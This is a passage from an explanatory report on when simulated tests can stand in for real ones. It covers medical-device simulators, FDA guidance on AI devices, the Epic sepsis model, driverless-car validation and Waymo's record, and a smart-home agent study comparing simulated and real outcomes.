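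The University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator, UVA/Padova, that could do this job. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2008 version as 13 differential equations for glucose and insulin, with 26 parameters that vary between patients. The simulated population had 100 children, 100 adolescents and 100 adults. As *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) explains, the simulator also modelled errors in the glucose sensor and the pump, so a controller could not rely on perfect measurements.

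The developers sampled the parameters from a joint distribution, which can preserve correlations between traits. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that modellers who take parameter ranges from the medical literature usually have to sample each parameter independently, because published studies contain little information about correlations. Independent sampling can produce a simulated patient whose traits are each normal but could not occur together in a real person.

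The simulator runs a day of automated insulin control for one subject in less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology* (2012), so a day for all 300 subjects would take less than ten minutes.

In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the pre-clinical testing of controllers. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (2018) reports that nobody had since conducted animal experiments to design such algorithms. The FDA thus allowed simulation results to support the claim that a controller behaved well enough to be tested in people, but those results could not establish that it would keep patients' blood sugar within a safe range. *Diabetes Technology* states that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in the body. It describes the simulator as useful for testing extreme situations, checking stability and ruling out poor designs.

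Two features made this a relatively easy case for a regulator. Human trials would still follow, so a controller that wrongly passed in simulation could harm volunteers but would not reach the market on that result alone. The simulator was also replacing trials in animals, which are themselves imperfect stand-ins for people, so it only had to be as informative as those trials, not as informative as a human trial.

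Some researchers still prefer to test on animals. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) argues that no set of simulated scenarios can include every disturbance a controller will encounter, and that simulations need validation in living subjects before human trials. It also acknowledges that animal results do not translate reliably to people.

### A breast-imaging trial with virtual women

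The FDA decided what the UVA/Padova simulator could replace. In another project, the agency's own scientists simulated a completed human trial to see whether the results would agree. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulation, called VICTRE. It compared ordinary digital mammography, which produces flat X-ray images, with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image.

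The human trial had supported an application to approve tomosynthesis on a Siemens machine. It took about four years and analysed data from 326 women, each of whom had both kinds of scan and so received two doses of radiation. Thirty-one radiologists read the images. For VICTRE, the researchers generated 3,000 virtual women, excluded 14 because of computational errors, and placed artificial tumours or calcium deposits in about two-thirds of the rest. They simulated how each breast was compressed and how the X-rays passed through it. Thirty computational readers then looked for the lesions. The simulated trial took five months, including about two weeks of computation for the final run.

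Both trials measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with a lesion as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The table shows how much tomosynthesis raised the AUC, with standard errors in brackets.

| Lesions | Change in simulation | Change in human trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.059 (0.006) | +0.043 (0.017) |
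| Masses | +0.090 (0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcifications | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The overall results agree well. Tomosynthesis was better in both trials, and chance could explain the difference between the two estimates.

The simulated and human trials estimated effects in opposite directions for calcifications. In both trials, tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications, so Badano and colleagues call the results consistent. But a hospital choosing a machine to find calcifications would want to know whether tomosynthesis is better or worse at it. The two estimates differ by 0.074, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, which chance would not often produce. However, the human trial included only 29 calcified lesions, and its result alone is compatible with no change. Either the simulated result for calcifications is wrong, or the human trial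 was too small to confirm it.

VICTRE also overestimated how well readers perform. Its readers had an AUC of 0.901 for mammography and 0.960 for tomosynthesis, compared with 0.818 and 0.861 in the human trial. One likely reason is that its readers had an easier task. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that they knew the shape and location of each possible lesion in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole image. The simulation was better at ranking the two methods than at estimating the accuracy of either.

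While developing the simulation, Badano and colleagues adjusted the artificial lesions until performance with mammography was similar to published values, so the mammography score is partly a product of calibration. To keep the ranking independent, they sensibly avoided analysing performance with tomosynthesis at this stage, and they did not tune the simulation to favour it.

VICTRE did not replace any patients in the approval of the Siemens machine, because the manufacturer had already submitted the human trial. It supported the claim that a simulated trial can in some cases provide useful evidence for regulators, and it added support for the claim that tomosynthesis detects lesions better on average. One comparison cannot show how often simulated trials lead to the right choice of method. A detection score also cannot show whether screening with tomosynthesis prevents advanced cancers.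 Researchers were still studying that question in a trial of more than 100,000 women when Pathmanathan and colleagues wrote in 2024.

Other simulated trials measure something even further from an outcome that matters to patients. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe FD-PASS, which tested a flow diverter, a mesh tube that directs blood away from a bulge in an artery supplying the brain. The researchers used 82 anatomical models, each with normal and high blood pressure, to obtain 164 virtual patients. They calculated how much the device slowed the blood inside the bulge and counted a reduction of more than 35 per cent as a success. The simulation can support a claim about blood speed, but doctors want the bulge to close, and a claim about closure also requires clinical evidence that the 35 per cent threshold predicts it.

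### Synthetic data in applications for AI devices

The 2023 guidance excluded standalone machine learning, and the FDA has addressed synthetic data for AI devices in other documents. Under its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, manufacturers may use synthetic data in an application, but they should explain fully how they generated the data and why it is fit for purpose.

The draft recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers not have access to the test data while they build the model. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. A synthetic dataset derived from the developer's own hospital records would not obviously be independent of the development data, because the generator could reproduce that hospital's peculiarities.

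The agency has also begun to build synthetic datasets. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes research on using them to supplement patient data. One dataset, M-SYNTH, helps developers compare AI systems that read mammograms. At a 2025 radiology meeting that Allyn reported on, Badano said there would never be enough patient images to test every promising algorithm. He also warned that synthetic data vary in reliability, and compared models based on knowledge of anatomy and physics with generative models.

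*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, by Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, is similarly cautious. It stresses fidelity, representativeness and transparency. The UK's medicines regulator helped to produce the report, but it is not official guidance.

Generative AI makes the problem harder because a user can type almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as conceding that the range of possible inputs may be too large for traditional testing on a representative sample. The FDA proposes drawing on how medicine assesses doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every case they might see.

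Under this proposal, a manufacturer would first run non-clinical benchmarks on the finished device, as configured for use, and then seek clinical confirmation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five forms of confirmation, in order of increasing rigour:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on real patient inputs from the past, with synthetic additions where data are thin.
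2. The device runs alongside normal care, but its outputs are hidden from the people providing that care.
3. Trained actors play patients and interact with the device.
4. Clinicians judge its responses to real cases.
5. Researchers conduct a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Synthetic data can therefore be used in benchmarks and to supplement real inputs. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues for requiring clinical confirmation as well, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, clinical routines or particular groups of patients. The FDA would match the evidence to the risk, so not every device would need a prospective study. The proposed risk scale resembles model risk in the 2023 guidance, but it combines the consequence of a wrong output with how independently the device acts.

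None of this is yet a rule. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published *GenAI* (2026). In October, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency had made finishing the January 2025 draft a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

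### Authorised devices without published clinical validation

While the FDA was working out these rules, AI devices continued to reach the market. The agency's public list of them grew from 950 in August 2024 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025) to 1,247 in July 2025 (Allyn). More than three-quarters of the devices on the later list were related to radiology.

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined the evidence for 521 authorised devices in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024). For 226 of them (43 per cent), they found no published clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on real patient data. Another 144 had retrospective validation, which uses existing records, and 148 had prospective validation, which follows patients from the start of the study. Only 22 devices had been tested in a randomised trial. A few had been tested on phantom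 images, which do not come from real patients, and the researchers did not count these tests as clinical validation.

The count shows that the public often cannot check the clinical evidence, but some of the 226 devices may still have had it, because manufacturers may give the FDA data that they do not publish. The categories also include devices that need very different levels of evidence. A program that measures the width of a blood vessel may need only a comparison with expert measurements on stored scans, while one that decides who receives urgent treatment could change what doctors do in ways that stored scans can't reveal.

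*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that 60 of 950 authorised devices had 182 recalls between them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

This association is a reason for concern, but it does not show that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their products may be more widely used, so more people can notice faults, or the companies may be more willing to cut validation when they need to launch. A software fault that a clinical study would have missed can also lead to a recall. A stronger test would compare validated and unvalidated devices of the same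 type, age and level of use.

### The Epic sepsis model outside its developer's data

Validation by the developer may also be too favourable, even when it uses real patients. One example is the sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. The model was meant to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

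Wong and colleagues tested the model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), using records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, much closer than Epic's figures to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

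At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, about two-thirds of the total.

Much of the discrepancy may come from timing. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after the onset of sepsis, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors may already have ordered tests or treatment, so a warning would be less useful. A correctly calculated AUC of 0.80 can therefore be misleading about how much warning a hospital will get.

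Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Adjusting the alert threshold would change the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Retraining the model on local data could change the AUC. The study also covered one medical centre and an old version of the model, so it is weak evidence about Epic's current products.

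The FDA had not authorised the sepsis model, so the model's performance was not a failure of the agency's review. That result does support the draft guidance's preference for test data from other sites. If real records from one set of hospitals can lead to such an optimistic estimate of performance at another, synthetic patients derived from those records are unlikely to correct it.

### Clearance by equivalence and checks after launch

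US law deliberately offers manufacturers an easier route than a clinical trial for each device, though critics of thin evidence sometimes write as if the FDA had meant to require one and failed. Under the 510(k) procedure, which most AI devices use, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one, and laboratory tests or stored patient data can be enough to show this.

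The argument for this route is that gathering evidence can disadvantage patients too. If a new program does the same job as an established one, a long trial could keep a slightly better tool out of hospitals while yielding little information. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the agency as balancing the regulation of new tools against access to low-risk products. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial devices and says that rules can be poorly calibrated in either direction.

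This is a good defence of clearing a low-risk device, but it also means that clearance supports only the claim that the device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device never had a clinical study, and the new one relies only on the comparison, neither has evidence that it improves patients' health. A hospital that treats clearance as such evidence is relying on a claim that the FDA did not assess. Equivalence is harder to judge when a device's behaviour is open-ended. Innolitics describes one cleared device, UpDoc, that uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions, which keeps the comparison manageable.

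The other part of the defence is that the FDA continues to oversee devices after launch. Manufacturers can then learn from far more patients than a trial would include, in the conditions where doctors use the device. The 2026 discussion paper asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could rerun benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted.

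Innolitics has also proposed that a language model generate synthetic test cases for each hospital every night and that another automated system supply the correct answers. These tests could reveal that a supplier had changed the underlying model without notice. They would be a weak measure of safety, because errors shared by the two systems could go undetected. The FDA's option of having independent clinicians review real cases would provide better evidence about patients, but would cost more.

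Only active monitoring can find some of the most serious failures. Nurses notice an alarm for a patient who is well, but nobody receives an alert about a patient the software missed. Wong and colleagues found the 1,709 missed cases by checking the records of every stay, including those without an alert. Complaints from staff would probably have revealed mostly false alarms.

The early recalls may mean that devices reached patients before anybody had tested them properly, or that surveillance found faults quickly. Both can be true of the same device, and in either case patients were exposed to the fault before the recall. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each level of risk would require. Lenz adds that the agency has allowed for such exchanges in earlier guidance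 but has been reluctant to make them in practice, and that the new monitoring proposals may need additional legal powers.

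## Automated driving: simulated miles and road miles

The maker of an artificial pancreas can follow its simulations with a clinical trial, but developers of driverless cars can't easily measure fatal crashes in a road trial. These crashes are so rare that a trial large enough to count them could take longer than the car stays in use. This is partly why the industry uses simulation, and regulators have had to decide when to accept a simulated drive as evidence.

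### Miles needed to show a human-level fatality rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel on the road to demonstrate their safety. They took their benchmarks from US crash statistics for 2013. They used the zero-failure bound for the first row of this table, and the other rows allow for failures.

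| What the miles should show, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if it never fails | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
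| The car is safer, if its true rate is 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in about 12.5 years and 11 billion miles in about 500 years. If the cars were 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to detect the improvement, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

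Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these figures low. They treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate from one year and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They also noted that many injuries and crashes go unreported. The formula also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive, and that the car stays the same throughout. But developers often change their software, and a strict assessor would restart the count after each change that might affect safety.

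In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who later reworked the problem with colleagues objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so the researcher would rather ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this reasoning and can reduce the number of miles needed, but it requires a defensible starting point. The researcher thinks simple calculations are still a useful check, because developers continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

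A few million miles without a failure would be enough to show that automated cars had injury and crash rates no higher than human drivers', but real cars will sometimes fail. Showing that the cars were safer than people would take an impractical number of miles, even for injuries and crashes, unless they were at least 25 per cent safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries, and that even comparing crash rates might take years. They recommended that developers also use other methods, including simulation, but warned that these too might not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

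### Six parts of a driving test

Simulated miles can make up for missing road miles only if their results carry over to the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) screened publications from 2018 onwards for *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and found 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure the reality gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. Of these, about 76 per cent try to reduce the gap, and 94 per cent report some procedure for measuring it or validating their method.

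The procedures compare very different things, so the second figure is less reassuring than it looks. The measurements fall into four families, which are what the sensors register, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Thirty-four studies measured safety outcomes, and just eight reported whether the car passed a test or how often it had to hand over control. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat most of the work, since 188 studies reported no public code, data or other material.

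A driving test is rarely wholly real or wholly simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide it into six components:

| Component | What it includes | Studies whose method simulated it | Studies that used real content for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, weather and light | 118 | 141 |
| Actors | Other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | 112 | 112 |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they deliver | 93 | 112 |
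| Localisation | The car's estimate of its own position | 82 | 67 |
| Actuation | Steering, braking and the motion of the vehicle | 87 | 64 |
| Control | The driving software and the computer that runs it | 88 | 54 |

Of the remaining studies, some left out a component or mixed real and simulated elements, some used only real content in the method itself, and some compared their results with another simulation. One project, Sim-on-Wheels, put virtual traffic around a real car with real sensors and controls. Readers can therefore learn little from a phrase such as "tested on a real vehicle" about whether the pedestrians, the rain or the camera images were real.

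Real content can also come from recorded video, which is good evidence about whether a camera system detects a cyclist in that video. It is poor evidence about whether the car would avoid the cyclist, because the recording stays the same whatever the car does. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the next image should show the cyclist further away, but it doesn't. A claim about avoidance requires a closed loop, in which the car's actions change the images its cameras receive next.

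Many of the studies try to make simulated images look more like photographs. This may help, but a safety claim depends on whether the car passes and fails the same tests in simulation as on the road. Researchers need evidence for both steps in the causal chain that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe: a discrepancy in the simulator may change the car's behaviour, and that change may alter the test result.

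Comparing simulated images with real ones does not reveal timing errors, which can make a simulation wrongly clear a car as safe. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour brakes for a pedestrian and stops one metre short. Improving the texture of the pedestrian's coat makes the images look better, but the car still brakes at the same moment and passes the test. If the real car's computer takes a tenth of a second longer than the simulated one to recognise the pedestrian, the real car travels another 1.4 metres before it brakes, and hits her.

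Several simulators can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a modelling error, much as the independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running matched tests and reporting both kinds of disagreement: false clearances and failures that occur only in simulation. Their study counts publications and does not estimate how often either occurs. It also leaves out unpublished industrial work, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the leading companies' private simulators.

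### Sprayed rain and real rain

Rain can be hard to reproduce even in physical tests. Some test tracks spray water from overhead nozzles so that engineers can try real sensors in repeatable rain. Operators usually describe such a test by its nominal intensity, the equipment's setting in millimetres per hour.

The nominal setting of a rain facility can be far from the rain it delivers. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, a German facility, where a nominal 50 millimetres per hour delivered an average of 31.2. An engineer whose sensor passed there could claim that it works in rain of about 31 millimetres per hour, but a claim about 50 could falsely clear the sensor for heavier rain than it was tested in. The paper also cites an experiment with a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar detected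 a target less well as the rain grew heavier, but detection partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the drops they produced.

Xia and colleagues then kept the equipment at one facility on its "drizzle" setting and measured the spray at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. Average intensity along five parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour, so two sensors less than two metres apart could have been exposed to quite different rain in the same test.

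The drops also differed from natural ones. In natural rain, larger drops generally fall faster, but much of the spray consisted of small, slow drops. The researchers compared the drops on each path with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China, and gave the path a score, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They also pointed a lidar at a dummy 20 metres away and compared the reflections with a dataset of 728 recordings from real rain.

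The path with the most realistic drops scored 0.69, but the lidar received far more reflections from the dummy there than it would in real rain of similar intensity. The two paths the researchers recommend gave more realistic lidar readings, although their drops scored only 0.43 and 0.46. Choosing a path only by the realism of its rain would therefore have overstated the lidar's performance in rain.

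This supports the narrow claim that some paths at this facility are better stand-ins for real rain than others. It does not show that even the best path is good enough, because the method ranks the paths but sets no minimum standard. The researchers used the lidar readings to make their recommendation, so they rightly don't count those readings as independent validation. They also tested only one setting, and they interpolated the drops and intensity on one recommended path from its neighbours, which can smooth out local variation.

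### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Regulators increasingly ask manufacturers to justify the simulator as well as the car. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments negotiate international vehicle rules. Its New Assessment/Test Method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about conditions outside that comparison. For example, a manufacturer that has compared its simulator with track tests only on dry days would need to explain why the simulator's results should hold on wet nights.

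The European Union put similar principles into law in 2022. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes an annex with a part on the credibility of virtual toolchains, the linked models and programs that produce a simulated test. It covers five properties:

- Capability: what the simulation can do, and what risks come with using it
- Accuracy: how well it reproduces the data it should match
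- Correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- Usability: what training and experience its users need
- Fitness for purpose: how well it suits the car's operating conditions and the assessment

The annex, like the FDA's method for medical devices, sets no single accuracy threshold for all models, so a manufacturer has to defend its own to the authority.

The context of use can also limit what a credible virtual test shows. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, checks manufacturers' simulations against physical tests, but its protocol allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that such a test does not establish how well the real sensors perceive the road. A good result may show that the car brakes correctly once it knows where a pedestrian is, but not that its camera would have detected her.

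The first worldwide rules for fully automated driving followed in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum had adopted them with support from major markets including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. After launch, manufacturers must monitor and report on its performance.

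That standard sets no number. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the March draft as relying on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance metrics. The rules state the property in the safety claim but leave the rate, and how confident anyone should be in it, to the manufacturer's argument. One good reason for this is that a fixed list of tests would invite manufacturers to build cars to pass those tests. The drawback is that two authorities could look at the same simulations and disagree.

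The package consists of a Global Technical Regulation and a parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the Global Technical Regulation, which requires virtual, track and road tests and a documented safety case. Countries turn such regulations into national law, and China told the forum that its own version would contain more detailed provisions. UN Regulation No. 185 sets out how authorities approve vehicles, including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News reported in June that the framework should enter into force about a month later.

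Many details about simulation were still unsettled after the vote. A proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs from just before the vote would have required manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply. That guidance was still a draft, due for review in September. Governments have also held a workshop on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the outstanding issues included levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, which an assessor would need to decide how much to trust a pass in simulation.

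The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, supports the rules. But its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). If a car meets the rules, its maker has satisfied an authority about its processes and evidence, but this does not measure the car's crash rate.

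### A realism score of 99.7 per cent

Companies sometimes summarise the quality of a simulator in one number. In March 2025, Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless trucks, said that its simulator was 99.7 per cent realistic. To get this figure, Waabi recreated real drives in the simulator and compared how its driving software moved the real truck and the virtual one.

This is a better test than comparing pictures, because it covers how sensors, software and vehicle motion together affect what the truck does. If the score means that the two paths differ by 0.3 per cent of the distance travelled, the error is about nine centimetres over 30 metres, the distance covered in roughly one second of motorway driving. A match that close would support the claim that the simulator reproduces the truck's movements well in the situations Waabi compared.

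A score of 99.7 per cent does not imply that 99.7 per cent of simulated verdicts are correct. In an invented example of 1,000 matched drives, the paths differ by 0.2 per cent in 990 routine drives and by 10 per cent, or three metres in every 30, in ten emergencies. The average difference is about 0.3 per cent, so the simulator scores 99.7. Yet it could give the wrong verdict in every emergency, where a developer most needs it. Waabi's simulator may do far better in emergencies, but a reader can't tell from the average alone.

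Such a score also depends on the choice of drives. It doesn't show how often the situations occur on real roads, or whether simulated drivers would react to the truck as people do. Waabi produced the figure itself and sells the technology it describes. For a safety claim, it would be more useful to disclose the number of matched drives, the share that were close to a collision, and the number of false clearances among them. A close match can be very valuable for estimating averages, as the Sim2Val results on distances between vehicles showed.

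### Waymo's reconstructed crashes and its road record

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, has published evidence about its cars from both simulation and real driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock had only about 1.3 million miles and 11 crashes to report for Google's fleet, far too little data to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

Simulation lets researchers study fatal crashes without waiting for them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a taxi service. They then reran the crashes in simulation with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers.

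In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, preventing the crash in 82 per cent of them and making it less severe in a further 10 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

The perfect result for initiators is less surprising than it sounds, because some of the original drivers had presumably been speeding or had run a red light, and a car that obeys the law would not create the same situation. This is a real safety benefit, but it comes from ordinary lawful driving and requires no exceptional skill in emergencies. The 39 responses are a harder test. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the police reports they used leave uncertainty about what happened before each crash, and that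 the software might perform differently from one run to the next.

A more basic limit is that every scenario began as a crash that human drivers had, so the study could not include crashes that only a driverless car would cause. The study supports the claim that Waymo's software could have prevented many of the deaths in the original crashes, but an estimate of the software's overall fatality rate would also have to include any new crashes it caused.

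Waymo's road record now provides much stronger evidence. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The match with the 82 per cent in the reconstructions is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

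| | Reconstructed crashes (2021) | Road record (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Waymo | Waymo |
| Evidence | 91 simulations of 72 fatal crashes | More than 270 million driverless miles |
| What the 82 per cent means | Share of crashes prevented when the software replaced the responding driver | Reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers |
| Status | Simulated | Field-tested |
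| What it leaves out | Crashes that only a driverless car would cause | Dangerous mistakes that injure nobody |

At the national rates Kalra and Paddock use, 270 million miles of human driving would result in about 208 reported injuries and three deaths. Because injuries are so common, a reduction of around four-fifths is far too large to be luck. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in 20 chance of covering that distance without a death, so the record supports a much weaker claim about deaths than about injuries.

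The main uncertainty about the injury figure is the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars record their own crashes, while many human crashes go unreported. Leaving out the unreported crashes would understate Waymo's advantage, so analysts have to estimate their number, and too high an estimate would overstate the advantage. The human benchmark also has to cover the same cities and kinds of road. Waymo has an interest in how these choices are made, so independent replication matters, even though a fair amount of error would not erase the effect.

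*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), an independent study from the University of Central Florida, compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It estimated that automated vehicles generally had a lower chance of an accident in similar situations, but about five times the chance at dawn and dusk and about twice the chance when turning. These figures combine several companies and older systems, and the study lacked data on how far the vehicles drove in each condition. They are weak evidence about Waymo in 2026, but they illustrate how automated vehicles can do well on average and poorly in particular conditions.

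Waymo's own fleet provided a clearer example in November 2026. Fortune reports that several of its cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to drive on city streets.

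The closures are consistent with the 82 per cent figure, which measures injury crashes. They happened after the period it covers, and since nobody was injured, they would not have changed it. "The car never enters a closed road" is an absence claim about a different property, and a handful of cars was enough to disprove it. Workers on a closed carriageway would reasonably want evidence for that claim, however few crashes the cars have elsewhere.

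The incident also casts doubt on whether the miles are independent, because cars that run the same software may all misread a row of cones in the same way, and one fault could endanger many sites. Waymo could support a narrower claim by reporting how many closures its cars had met, how many they had entered, and which software version they were running. It could also reconstruct the November closures in simulation and vary the cones, signs and police cars. That would be a good way to find related faults and check a repair, but Waymo would still have to measure on the road how often the repaired cars enter closures.

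## Experiments that repeat simulated tests in the real world

A developer can check whether simulated passes are reliable by running the same cases in reality and comparing the results case by case. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that program and control physical machines, reports that researchers rarely measure whether a simulated pass transfers to the real robot. The existing experiments are mostly small, but some have found failures that more simulation would have missed.

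### Smart lights and an independent camera

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, compared simulated and real tests of AI agents that run smart homes. They gave the same commands to a simulated home, SimuHome, and to a real one that ran on the automation program Home Assistant. They used a camera to judge the physical results. They first measured the brightness of its picture with the light on and off, and used the camera only if the difference was much larger than the ordinary variation. Some sessions failed this check because of midday sun or dusk. When no qualified reading was available, the researchers recorded an abstention so that missing evidence would not be counted as agreement.

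In the main experiment, which used a fixed plan of commands, all 240 light trials passed in SimuHome. The number that passed in the real home depended on which check was used.

| Check | What had to be true | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The response to the command already shows the new state | 240 |
| Reported state | The home's software reports the right state after a set delay | 20 |
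| Observable effect | The camera shows the right state after the same delay | 42 |
| Settled effect | The light is in the right state once it has settled | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera happened when a command turned a light off and the check followed within a quarter of a second. In at least 22 of them, the home's software already reported the light as off while the camera showed it still on. A developer who compared the simulator only with the software's records would have missed those failures.

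SimuHome had passed every trial, so the 42 failures are false clearances, a rate of 17.5 per cent. That rate depends on the delays the researchers chose. It would have been zero if they had always waited for the light to settle, and probably higher than 17.5 per cent if they had always checked within a tenth of a second. Even if the trials were independent, the 240 passes with settled lights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent.

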